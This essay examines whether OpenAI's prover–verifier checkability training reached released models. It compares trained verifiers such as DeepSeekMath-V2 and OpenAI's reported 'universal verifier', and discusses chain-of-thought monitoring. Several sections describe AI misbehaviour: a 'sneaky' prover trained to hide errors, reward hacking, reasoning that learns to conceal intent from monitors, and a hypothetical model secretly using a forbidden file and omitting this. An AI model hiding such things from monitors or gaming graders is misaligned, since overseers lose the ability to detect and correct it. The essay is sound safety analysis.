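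DeepSeek reported in its 2025 paper on R1 that this reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but used it anyway because people preferred the more readable text. So at least one developer has openly accepted some loss of performance for readability in a released model. This doesn't show that a developer would accept a loss as large as the one in the 2024 experiments, where the model gave up half of the accuracy gain.

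The language reward also has almost nothing to do with whether a reader can find a mistake. The sneaky solution that makes Shawna 15 years old and her father 75 is entirely in English, so it would get the full reward. A fixed calculation produces the score, so training has no sneaky role and no verifier that gets harder to fool over time. A chain of thought in one language is easier to read than one in two, which may help a checker a little, but DeepSeek was training for a much simpler property than checkability.

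R1's users can read its chain of thought, so a jumble of languages is a visible defect in the product. This gave DeepSeek another reason to care about the problem, one that OpenAI didn't share because it hid its models' chain of thought from users.

The table applies the test to these cases. "Not disclosed" means that the developer's description leaves the point open.

| Candidate | Weaker verifier, retrained over rounds | Helpful and sneaky roles | Reward for convincing the verifier | Released model | Developer reports checkability training |
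|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2024 experiment | Yes | Yes | Yes | None named | Yes, as an experiment |
| GPT-5: sycophancy score as reward | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Yes | No |
| GPT-5: reward for admitting failure | Not disclosed | No; impossible tasks instead | No; reward for honesty | Yes | No |
| GPT-6 Astra: training against GPT-Red | No | Attacker only | No | Yes | No |
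| GPT-6.2 Astra: clearer documents | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's beneficial-trait experiment | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None named | No |
| DeepSeek-R1: language consistency | No; a word count | No | No | Yes | No |

No released model is known to have used prover–verifier checkability training. DeepSeekMath-V2 and OpenAI's reported "universal verifier" both involve trained verifiers, but a trained verifier is only one part of the method.

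### How much the silence shows

A developer might use checkability training without mentioning it. The more likely a developer would be to report using the method, the more its silence suggests that it didn't.

Suppose someone starts with a 10 per cent chance that OpenAI used the method for a particular model. If OpenAI would disclose such a thing half the time, silence lowers the chance to about 5 per cent:

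(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 0.053

Assume a 10 per cent chance that OpenAI used the method in a released model. If OpenAI would disclose this only one time in ten, a system card that doesn't mention the method lowers the chance only to about 9 per cent. The 10 per cent figure is invented, but the example shows why a missing mention isn't enough to conclude that the method wasn't used.

There is some reason to think OpenAI would mention checkability training if it had used it in a released model. The method is already public, so naming it would reveal little. OpenAI named safe-completions in the GPT-5 system card and directed readers to the paper on it. The company would presumably also like to report that one of its own safety techniques was used in a product, especially after writing in 2024 that it expected such methods to be "instrumental" in building systems whose outputs people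 can verify.

But the methods that OpenAI names in its cards mostly appear alongside a safety result, such as fewer sycophantic answers or fewer successful attacks, and better-explained maths solutions don't fit easily among those results. OpenAI also gives the least detail about reinforcement learning, perhaps because competitors would find it useful. The three cards that don't mention checkability training aren't three separate pieces of evidence, because OpenAI reused the same paragraph in each.

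Legally required disclosures aren't much help either. In the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written for European Union regulators and the public, OpenAI says its disclosures concern the types and quantities of training data. Such a summary has no obvious place to describe how a company calculates its rewards.

The lack of any mention of prover–verifier training is some evidence that it wasn't used, though it probably shouldn't lower anyone's estimate of the chance that it was used by much more than half. OpenAI's statement about chain-of-thought grading in Astra deserves more weight, because OpenAI is disclosing something about the training there. The passages on training for GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 contain no equivalent statement.

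### Possible reasons for not adopting it

If OpenAI didn't adopt the method, it doesn't appear to have said why. Several facts that might explain such a decision are documented, but linking any of them to it is an inference. It's also possible that nobody ever made a decision, since many published techniques never reach a product.

The loss of accuracy is documented. In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI called reducing the gap an important goal for future alignment research, so it evidently didn't consider the problem solved. The gap may also have put off the people who build OpenAI's products. This is an inference, though it would fit Leike's prediction about competitive markets.

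OpenAI has accepted other tradeoffs for safety. It monitors GPT-6 Astra for signs of misbehaviour when customers have it use tools, and says the computing cost is significant. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Leike would call such a delay a time-to-deployment tax. Neither the monitoring nor the delay makes a model's answers less accurate, so a company could accept both and still refuse to sell a model that gets more problems wrong.

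Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs training problems with known answers, which is a good reason not to use it for legal advice, where nobody has a list of correct answers. But that's not a good reason to avoid it for maths, because ordinary training for correct answers needs the same list. They say the method is general as long as the final answers come from a finite set of labels. That condition would cover much of what developers already use for reinforcement learning.

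OpenAI's 2024 experiments used one dataset of easy problems, and the models had "no extensive post-training", the long process that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. The published results don't show whether checkability training would work on a finished product, or whether it would interfere with everything else the product had learned. A cautious developer would want to test this first, but it is not known whether OpenAI did.

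OpenAI's researchers took settings such as the learning rate from ChatGPT's post-training defaults. This makes it less likely that the method was incompatible with how OpenAI trains its products.

Several people who knew the method best are documented as having left OpenAI in 2024, but Chen and McAleese worked on o1, so the company didn't lose all its knowledge of the method at once. We can only guess whether it lost the people who would have argued for using it.

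OpenAI's research on checkability overlapped with its work on reasoning models, so the dates don't quite fit the idea that it dropped checkability when it turned to reasoning models in late 2024. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, recalls that OpenAI already had results in mid-2023 that gave it confidence it could scale up the training of reasoning models. That project, called RLSlow, had reached this point about a year before the checkability paper came out. The line of research that became o1 may have had the company's attention all along.

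On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* (2026), the guidelines say that automated graders shouldn't be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring of their chains of thought. The verifier in the 2024 experiments was an automated grader that saw this reasoning. Under the guidelines OpenAI could no longer use the original method on a hidden chain of thought, but it could still train a verifier to grade visible answers.

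The guidelines came more than two years after the paper, so they can't explain a decision made in 2024. Kirchner and colleagues had already warned about optimisation pressure on the chain of thought, which is the concern behind the guidelines. That concern could have discouraged OpenAI from using the method well before the company wrote a rule, but there is no record that it did.

The most plausible reason may be that OpenAI had less need for checkability training after its product changed. In the 2024 experiments, people had to read the model's working. With o1 they read a separate answer, so the working could become very hard to read without users noticing. OpenAI could then train for accuracy and still show people a tidy explanation. That would have removed the complaint customers were most likely to make, about unreadable output, though a tidy explanation doesn't necessarily let readers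 catch mistakes. This account is inferred from how the product works, not from anything OpenAI has said.

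## Trained verifiers as a source of reward

Developers train models to grade other models' work and use the grades as reward. People who think part of checkability training survived at OpenAI usually point to the verifier. But a grader can greatly improve a model's accuracy without making its solutions easier to follow, which was the purpose of OpenAI's 2024 verifier.

### Reward without an answer key

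For grade-school maths, a program can compute the reward by comparing the model's final answer with the correct one. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) argues that this isn't enough, because a model can reach the right number through bad logic or luck, and a problem that asks for a proof may have no number to compare.

Suppose two models are asked to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is always even. One gives two examples, 3 + 5 = 8 and 7 + 9 = 16, and concludes that the claim is true. The other writes the numbers as 2*a* + 1 and 2*b* + 1, whose sum is 2(*a* + *b* + 1). Both reach the same conclusion because it was given in the question, but only the second model proves it.

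A trained grader can tell the two apart by reading them. To make one, a developer has people score a sample of solutions and trains a model to predict the scores. That model can then score as many new solutions as reinforcement learning requires, including solutions to problems with no answer key.

This only works if judging a solution is easier than writing one, an assumption that Kirchner and colleagues describe as common to many methods for supervising capable AI. Shao and colleagues point out that people can find faults in a proof without a correct one to compare it with. They also argue that a proof is more likely to be valid if many attempts to find a fault have failed. If a grader has a 30 per cent chance of detecting a particular mistake on each reading, and the readings are independent, the chance that ten readings all miss it is about 3 per cent (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). But readings by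 the same model aren't really independent, and if the model can't detect a certain kind of mistake, rereading the proof won't help.

Training tends to encourage the mistakes a verifier misses, because a solution containing them still gets full reward. In its 2024 game, OpenAI trained the sneaky prover to make such mistakes so that the next verifier could learn to catch them. Any trained grader has the same problem, but there are other ways to deal with it.

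### The "universal verifier"

On 4 August 2025, three days before GPT-5 came out, the technology news outlet The Information published *Why 'Universal Verifiers' Are OpenAI's Secret Weapon*, a column by Stephanie Palazzolo and Rocket Drew. They wrote that reinforcement learning works best when researchers can verify results quickly, but that developers wanted to use it in difficult fields such as biology, programming and medicine.

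Other outlets then repeated the story in different versions. A week later Mike Kaput, who co-hosts a podcast for the Marketing AI Institute, summarised the column. He described a universal verifier as a model that grades another model's work and draws on research from multiple sources. In maths, he said, it would check each step. Kaput said the column only speculated about whether the verifier had helped OpenAI reach a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.

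The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely* summarised an article from The Information, *Inside OpenAI's Rocky Path to GPT-5*. The Decoder reported that the verifier automatically rates the quality of responses, even for creative writing, and presented its use in the olympiad model as fact. It added that Jerry Tworek, an OpenAI researcher, had suggested that this reinforcement learning system could become the basis for artificial general intelligence. Tworek's view comes from inside the company, but it doesn't explain how the verifier works.

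Neither summary states that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with the verifier. Kaput said OpenAI was using the verifier in ChatGPT, and The Decoder mentioned it in an article about GPT-5, so readers could easily infer that it had been used to train GPT-5.

There is also some evidence against the connection. Sheryl Hsu, one of the three people on OpenAI's core olympiad team, discussed the project in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025). She said that working on hard problems for a long time and "being able to grade outputs that aren't single answers" were general abilities that had contributed to the result. Then she said, "It's not in GPT‑5", and that OpenAI hoped to add these capabilities to future models.

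Hsu's remark is the closest thing on record to confirmation that OpenAI had a new grading method. If that is what people mean by the universal verifier, GPT-5 didn't have it, though she may have meant that GPT-5 lacked the whole package and not necessarily each part of it. GPT-5 could still have had an earlier or simpler grader. Hsu's remark is consistent with OpenAI's statement at the time, which a reader quoted on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI called the olympiad model experimental and said its new techniques were for future models. The company may well have used them since, but readers couldn't tell from the paragraph about reasoning in its later system cards, which hasn't changed.

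Paul Roetzer, Kaput's co-host, thought "secret weapon" was probably an exaggeration. He said other developers had talked publicly about working on similar graders and that OpenAI might be a month or two ahead. If he is right, the fact that OpenAI has a verifier is very weak evidence of where the idea came from.

Commentators made the link to the 2024 game. One forum user, proverestimator, asked whether the verifier might resemble prover–estimator debate, in which one model breaks an argument into smaller claims and another estimates how likely each is to be true. The post also noted a similarity to OpenAI's prover–verifier games. The user showed no inside knowledge, and no source with knowledge of OpenAI's training is known to have made the connection.

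### The guess about o1

A writer had made a similar guess about o1 just after OpenAI previewed the model in September 2024. The post, *Is OpenAI's o1 architecture hidden in plain sight?*, appeared on the site of Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers. The writer suggested that helpful provers might produce clear, correct chains of thought to guide o1's final answers, perhaps with several rounds of critique, but called this speculation and was unsure how OpenAI would use the provers and verifiers.

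The prover–verifier game is a poor explanation for how much better o1 reasoned, because it improved accuracy less than plain training for correct answers did. The game made reasoning more legible, but OpenAI hid the chain of thought that it would have made legible. The checkability paper had come out two months before o1, and two of its authors worked on o1. OpenAI could have used some version of the game on the answers o1 showed users, but the post contains no evidence that it did.

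### Calibration and the olympiad result

In *How Confident Are You, ChatGPT?*, Akkus doubts that a universal verifier was the key to the olympiad result and proposes calibration as the explanation instead. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct. Akkus suggests that OpenAI rewarded the model for confident correct answers and penalised it for confident wrong ones.

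The evidence comes mostly from problem six, the only one the model failed to solve. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Hsu said the team had put a lot of computing power into it. The model ended with "No answer" instead of making up a proof. Her teammate Noam Brown said professors had complained that when earlier reasoning models didn't know an answer, they gave very convincing wrong ones, perhaps with a flipped inequality. He said the new model would admit that it didn't know, "at least more frequently". Alex Wei, the third member of the team, told Scientific American that one early sign of progress was that the model knew what it didn't know.

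Akkus also found expressions of confidence and doubt, such as "good" and "seems hard", in the solutions OpenAI released. Akkus interprets these as the model judging its own work and considers this strong evidence against a separate verifier.

Calibration training itself is simple to describe. Suppose the penalty is the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time but always claims 90 per cent confidence gets an average penalty of 0.33:

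0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.33

If the model's stated confidence is 60 per cent instead, the average penalty falls to 0.24, the lowest possible unless the model becomes more accurate. The model therefore does best when its stated confidence matches its real chance of being right.

Calibration training needs something to determine whether each answer is right. For a written proof, that means an expert or a grader, so large-scale calibration training on proofs would probably need a verifier too. Akkus rightly warns that a model can learn to fool an imperfect verifier, but a calibration reward has the same weakness if an imperfect verifier decides which proofs are right. A verifier can supply the reward in training and play no part afterwards, so the model could have been trained with one even though it seemed to have none during the contest.

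OpenAI taught GPT-5 to admit failure using impossible tasks, which needed no grader to decide whether a solution was right. That training might carry over to a problem that is merely too hard. Calibration could therefore explain the "No answer" without a verifier, but it doesn't explain how the model learned to write correct proofs for the other five problems.

OpenAI's researchers didn't settle the matter. Wei told Sequoia Capital that the early excitement came from progress on "hard-to-verify tasks", after a period when reinforcement learning had focused on tasks with verifiable rewards. Brown said the techniques were general and that OpenAI had used them or planned to use them in other systems. When the interviewer asked about running many agents in parallel, he said the team probably couldn't go into much detail. Hsu's comment about grading suggests some kind of verifier, while the comments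 about problem six suggest some attention to calibration, and both could be true.

None of this points to the 2024 game in particular. Wei said the team hadn't optimised as hard for human readability, which would be odd if the training had grown out of a method for making solutions readable. Brown said that the work was mostly Wei's and that Wei had been developing the technique for a while. Neither they nor Hsu were among the authors of the checkability paper. (Researchers do of course use their colleagues' ideas, so the author list is only weak evidence.)

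### Weak graders and strong graders

Whether training with a grader makes solutions easier to check depends heavily on how capable the grader is. In the earlier problem about Shawna's father, one solution shows that 3 × 3 = 9 and 5 × 9 = 45, and another gives only the number 45. A small verifier that can't reliably solve the problem has almost no basis for judging the bare answer, but it may be able to follow the two multiplications, so the prover can get a higher score by writing out the steps.

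A strong grader solves the problem itself, gets 45 and gives both solutions full marks. With a calculator or a search engine, it would need the written steps even less. The reward then depends on whether the solution is correct and hardly at all on whether anyone else could check it. This fits the 2024 experiments, in which a verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read.

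A developer that mainly wants accuracy should prefer the strong grader, because it makes fewer mistakes and won't penalise a correct solution just because a step is difficult. That same strength is a drawback when the goal is legibility, which is why OpenAI deliberately used a less able grader in 2024.

Developers can also instruct a strong grader to reward clarity, but the result then depends on how well they write the instructions and on what the grader rates as clear. A model that can fill in a missing page of algebra may rate the step as obvious when a person would need an hour to reconstruct it. A weak verifier fails to follow some steps itself, so it doesn't have to predict where a reader would struggle, though it doesn't always fail where a person would.

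If Kaput's description is accurate, the universal verifier is closer to a strong grader than to the 2024 verifier. A verifier that looks things up in several sources may have more information than the model it grades. OpenAI might have built it that way to get reliable rewards in fields like medicine, where a fluent answer can easily be wrong. OpenAI would have no reason to weaken the grader for that purpose.

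### DeepSeekMath-V2

OpenAI has disclosed almost nothing about its verifier, but DeepSeek has described one in detail. DeepSeekMath-V2, from November 2025, writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language, and Shao and colleagues explain how they trained it:

1. They collected 17,503 contest problems and had a language model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or missing details, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.
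2. They trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and then score it. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematicians' score, as long as it used the required format.
3. They trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to check the verifier's criticisms. Without it, the verifier could get full reward for giving a bad proof 0 on the basis of faults that didn't exist.
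4. They trained a proof generator, which has the prover's job, using the verifier's score as its reward. The generator started from the verifier's own weights.
5. They added the generator's harder proofs to the verifier's training data and began another round.

DeepSeek trained the meta-verifier on mathematicians' ratings of the verifier's criticisms, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so inventing a fault could reduce the reward to zero. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed just as accurate. The ratings may somewhat overstate the improvement, since they came from the same meta-verifier used to train the verifier.

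A further change concerned the generator's honesty. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find faults. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward:

- Total reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score
- Self-assessment score = (1 − difference between the generator's score and the verifier's) × the meta-verifier's rating

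If the format is right and the meta-verifier gives the generator's written assessment of its proof a perfect rating, a sound proof that the generator also scores as sound earns a reward of 1. Under the same conditions, a worthless proof earns 0.24 if the generator admits it is worthless and nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. The generator therefore has a reason to admit failure, but a much stronger one to solve the problem.

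A trained verifier taught DeepSeekMath-V2 to judge its own proofs, and on problems it can't fully solve, the model usually identifies the real faults in them. A model that says "No answer" to an olympiad problem may therefore have learned to do so from a verifier. For Akkus's argument, this means that the behaviour can't be evidence that OpenAI did not use a verifier, though OpenAI may not have used DeepSeek's method.

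DeepSeek also reduced its need for human labels. For each new proof, it generated many independent analyses and had the meta-verifier check the ones that reported faults. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If no analysis found a genuine fault, the proof got the full score of 1. DeepSeek discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and DeepSeek says the labels agreed well with experts' judgements. But if every analysis overlooks the same flaw, the proof still gets full marks, and the next verifier is trained on that wrong score.

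DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with a best human score of 90. This took a lot of computation at answer time. For each problem, the model generated 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians assessed the final proofs, so the scores don't depend on the verifier's grading. DeepSeek also reports that the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on its own set of 91 problems, but that result is less convincing because DeepSeek's verifier graded the proofs.

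The table compares this training with OpenAI's main 2024 experiment.

| | OpenAI's 2024 game | DeepSeekMath-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the verifier | About a thousandth of the prover's original training compute | Comparable; the generator starts from the verifier's weights |
| Source of correctness labels | Known final answers | Mathematicians at first, then automated grading |
| Later verifiers learn from the prover's output | Yes | Yes |
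| Sneaky role | Yes | None described |
| Test of whether people can check the solutions more easily | Yes | None described |

DeepSeekMath-V2 overcomes a major limitation of the 2024 method, which needed a known answer to every training problem. But it uses a kind of grader that removes the pressure towards simple explanations. DeepSeek uses more computing for verification as the generator improves, so that the verifier can keep up, whereas OpenAI restarted its verifier from the same small model every round.

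The closest match to DeepSeek's method in the 2024 paper is iterative goodharting, the version without roles, which did not improve legibility in the pilot study. The comparison is loose because DeepSeek's verifier is much stronger and explains its scores, but the pilot result is a reason not to assume that retraining a verifier makes proofs easier for people to check.

DeepSeek's scoring rules favour explicit proofs, since full marks require clear justification of every step and missing details can cost half the score. Training with these rules may well make proofs easier to check than training on final answers would. If so, the benefit comes from a capable grader applying a written standard. The rules don't require a proof to be simple enough for a weak reader, and a proof that justifies every step can be exhausting to read.

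### MaxProof

MiniMax, another AI developer, used a trained verifier in MaxProof, a 2026 proof-writing system. *How MiniMax Turned a Reward-Hacking Disaster Into Olympiad Gold* (2026), a podcast episode written by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and read by AI voices, presents the project as a response to a botched audit. MiniMax's model trailed GPT-5.5 by more than 20 points on standalone proof-writing benchmarks, but with MaxProof it passed the gold-medal threshold on both the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and the 2026 USAMO, the US national olympiad.

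The title of MiniMax's paper mentions "population-level test-time scaling", which suggests that much of the gain came from producing and comparing many proofs at answer time, as DeepSeek's did. That would explain how a middling proof writer scored so high. But an AI-generated podcast isn't a strong source for technical details, and the scores measure accuracy, not how easily people could check the proofs.

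If the episode's title is right about the reward hacking, MiniMax ran into the problem that the sneaky prover was supposed to solve, but its solution isn't necessarily a version of the 2024 game. DeepSeek also found that one of its models could earn reward dishonestly, and it responded by adding a second grader rather than training a prover to deceive.

### What would count as descent

The simplest evidence that a later system descends from the 2024 method would be a statement from someone who worked on that system, or a technical paper that builds on the method by name. Kim and Lee's work qualifies because they modified the prover–verifier game, though in a research experiment and not in a product.

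If a developer does not say whether it drew on the 2024 work, its system's design could be evidence that it did, but only if the design includes a feature that developers would be unlikely to choose for other reasons. A deliberately weak verifier would be the strongest evidence, because a developer who cared only about accuracy would want a stronger one. A prover with both a helpful and a sneaky role would be almost as strong. A system that had both features and trained a new verifier on the sneaky solutions in each round would very probably owe something to the 2024 work.

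Using a trained grader makes later work similar to prover–verifier training, but doesn't by itself show that the work drew on it. Kirchner and colleagues say that their verifier's training objective is similar to one from 2022, which OpenAI used to train reward models on people's preferences, so a later grader could come straight from that older work. Retraining a grader on a model's latest output doesn't show a link either, because it is an obvious step once the model has learned to exploit the old grader.

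By this standard, DeepSeekMath-V2 resembles the 2024 game but shows no sign of being based on it. The universal verifier is harder to classify because little is known about its design. OpenAI could largely settle the question by disclosing how capable the verifier was compared with the model it graded, and whether the company trained any model to fool it.

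## Hidden chains of thought and the rule against grading them

OpenAI's 2024 method rewarded a model for writing a chain of thought that convinced a verifier. The company now tries to base rewards only on a model's answers and actions, not on the content of its chain of thought. It avoids grading the chain of thought because it wants to read the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to leave those signs out.

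In the checkability paper, Kirchner and colleagues also raised the risk of hidden intent. It was one reason they suggested having a second model, a translator, write the explanation. They didn't test whether their training made the prover hide anything when it was trying to help.

The risk may be greater with prover–verifier training than with ordinary grading, because the prover plays a sneaky role on half of its attempts and earns reward in that role by writing reasoning that conceals an error. Even if the model does this only when instructed to, it is an odd skill to teach a model whose reasoning the developer later hopes to trust.

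### Why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning

OpenAI's explanation appears in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which came out on 12 September, eight weeks after the checkability results. The safety argument goes like this:

1. If the chain of thought is legible and reflects how the model really reasons, OpenAI can monitor it, for example for signs that the model is manipulating the user.
2. Monitoring works only if the model can express its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI can't train the chain of thought to comply with its policies or to please users.
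3. Without that training, the chain of thought may contain things that OpenAI doesn't want users to see.

OpenAI also listed user experience and competitive advantage as factors, but it didn't explain them or say how much each counted. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI didn't want rivals to train their models on its reasoning text. He builds software with language models and was unhappy with the decision to hide that text.

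The safety argument supports not grading the chain of thought more strongly than it supports hiding it. If someone asks how to make a dangerous chemical, the model might write down part of the method before refusing, which is a reason to hide that text. That reason doesn't apply to harmless maths, such as working out the age of Shawna's father, yet OpenAI hid that kind of reasoning too. Competitive advantage would explain this, because a rival can learn from that reasoning as easily as from any other.

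OpenAI's account of o1 also contains an apparent conflict. The company reported good results from "integrating our policies for model behavior into the chain of thought", but also wrote that it couldn't train the chain of thought to comply with policy. Both could be true if OpenAI taught the rules through worked examples and then based its rewards only on the answers. It didn't explain the apparent conflict in the post.

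OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages. To make up for some of them, it said it was teaching o1 to include useful ideas from the chain of thought in its answers, and it showed users a model-written summary of the reasoning. This is the closest OpenAI came to promising o1's users an answer they could check. But the useful ideas aren't always the ones a checker needs. For example, an answer could include the substitution that solves an equation but omit the test of whether that substitution is valid.

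It's also hard to train a model to include the useful ideas from its chain of thought in its answer without grading the chain of thought, because a grader would have to read it to find out what those ideas were. The model might then score better by writing down fewer ideas as it reasons. OpenAI could avoid the problem by training on good examples, or by grading each answer without looking at the chain of thought, but it hasn't disclosed what it did.

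### How the policy became stricter

OpenAI's 2024 statement covered only policy compliance and user preferences. A verifier that scores whether a solution is correct doesn't obviously measure either, so the statement didn't clearly rule out checkability training on the chain of thought.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, published on 10 March 2025, went further. It recommended that developers avoid all strong optimisation pressure directly on the chains of thought of their most advanced reasoning models, at least until researchers understand the effects better, and advised "extreme caution" even with light pressure. OpenAI's September 2026 reinforcement learning guidelines are stricter still and say automated graders shouldn't see the reasoning at all.

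The 2025 recommendation came from *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues. They found that strong pressure on a model's reasoning can make that reasoning less revealing without ending the misbehaviour.

Part of that research resembles the 2024 game in that a weaker model read a stronger model's working. Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o to monitor for cheating while OpenAI trained its most advanced reasoning model on programming tasks. For two widespread kinds of cheating, a monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs caught 60 per cent of cases, while one that also saw the chain of thought caught 95 per cent.

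But the monitor's findings didn't become part of the model's reward. They went to researchers, who then repaired the tasks that allowed cheating.

Even this may put slight pressure on the reasoning. If researchers repair only the loopholes that a monitor finds, the model may end up using the ones the monitor can't find. Baker and colleagues had no evidence that this had happened, but they thought it possible. Google also uses its monitors this way. *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's review of the model's safety report, quotes the company as calling their signals a "valuable flywheel" for hardening its systems. Google avoids training directly against the monitors or using their output as a training signal.

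Leaving the chain of thought ungraded doesn't guarantee that people can read it, as the 2024 model trained only for correct answers shows. Baker and colleagues were more optimistic, arguing that because a language model learns from human text, the reasoning that helps it most is likely to be in ordinary human language.

These results are compatible, since the readers were looking for different things. A monitor may need only one frank sentence about skipping the tests to catch a model cheating, while a person checking a solution has to follow every step. A chain of thought can therefore be good enough for a monitor and still be useless to someone checking the maths. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) has since introduced separate tests of how useful a chain of thought is to a monitor.

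### The monitorability tax

Baker and colleagues use the term "monitorability tax" for what a developer gives up to keep its models' reasoning useful for monitoring. They name three temptations to put pressure on the chain of thought:

- A developer that wants to show the reasoning to users has to make it comply with its usage policies.
- Training against a monitor can produce a more capable and apparently better-behaved model, at least with light pressure.
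- Shorter reasoning costs less to generate and gives users faster answers.

The first is fairly easy to remedy, because a second model can write a summary for users. The other two are harder to replace. The tax is that a developer who resists them may have to release a slightly less capable model or pay more to run it.

The legibility tax from the 2024 experiments is also a loss of performance in exchange for text that someone else can read, but the two differ in almost every other way.

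| | Legibility tax | Monitorability tax |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer does | Rewards solutions that convince a weak verifier | Keeps rewards off the chain of thought |
| What the developer gives up | Accuracy: about half the gain from training for correctness in OpenAI's experiment | Some capability, or cheaper and faster reasoning |
| What the developer gets | Solutions whose correctness people can judge | Reasoning that may reveal misbehaviour |
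| Who reads the text | Anyone who needs to check the solution | Mainly the developer and its monitors |

The sizes of the two taxes are hard to compare because they were measured on different tasks. OpenAI said it would forgo only a small improvement by not grading the chain of thought, whereas the legibility tax in its maths experiment was large. That might help to explain why OpenAI accepted the monitorability tax but isn't known to have accepted the legibility tax in a released model. However, accepting the legibility tax gives customers a benefit they can see, because answers become easier to check, while a monitor that runs at the developer gives them no visible benefit.

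A developer can't get both benefits from the same text. Suppose a model can't solve the problem about Shawna's father, but finds the answer in a file it wasn't supposed to open. Its chain of thought might read: "The file says 45, so I'll write some steps that end there." A monitor would learn a lot from that sentence. A verifier looking for a convincing solution would probably prefer the steps without it, and enough training on the verifier's scores could teach the model to leave it out. The remaining text would be easier to check as maths, but readers wouldn't know that the model had used the file.

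The conflict is less direct when the hidden chain of thought and the shown answer are separate texts. A developer could leave the chain of thought ungraded and train the answer to convince a verifier, but would then give up some performance for each choice.

### When graders saw the reasoning by accident

Developers have had trouble following their own policies. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that during reinforcement learning it had given some grader models the chains of thought of the models they were scoring. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant, and in the worst case under 3.8 per cent of samples were involved, according to OpenAI. The company discovered this by running a new detection system on past training. It concluded that the grading was unlikely to have had much effect on monitorability.

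OpenAI gave an early draft to outside researchers, who responded in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of trajectories, which are complete attempts at a task. The review discusses two main pieces of evidence:

- Seeing the chain of thought made no easily measurable difference to the rewards that the graders gave.
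- A score for monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI, and judged that this evidence removed 80 per cent of the additional worry about the risk of releasing the models. The remaining worry was about effects too small or too specific for the tests to detect. For example, two graders that can't see the reasoning might disagree 3 per cent of the time because their instructions differ slightly. OpenAI's comparison could then easily miss a grader that changes its score 1 per cent of the time because of something in the chain of thought.

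The reviewer's example is a model that mentions a desire for power in one in a thousand of the affected attempts, with a grader that marks down those attempts and no others. Over the whole of training, the share of attempts that the grader marks down is tiny:

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%, or 15 in a million

The model could still learn to stop mentioning the desire, and its monitorability score wouldn't change if the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. The reviewer argued that OpenAI's training runs may be so large that even a tiny fraction of one exceeds the training in almost any published experiment on the subject. But the review gives the fraction as 150 in a million, which is ten times too high, and correcting it weakens the argument. Outsiders can't work out by how much, because OpenAI keeps the amount of training secret.

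OpenAI also ran experiments in which it graded the chain of thought, and all but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models. The reviewer found the experiments convincing for the properties OpenAI had measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, but thought that a rare admission of bad intentions might disappear faster. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3 per cent chance that the accidental grading had suppressed such admissions. Even then, a monitor would probably detect an attempt by the model to do something damaging. The main loss would be early evidence that something was wrong with the model.

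Anthropic's lapses affected a larger share of training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed the chain of thought to the reward in about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed less than 0.01 per cent of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed the chain of thought when training Claude Opus 4, apparently because it hadn't made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid doing so.

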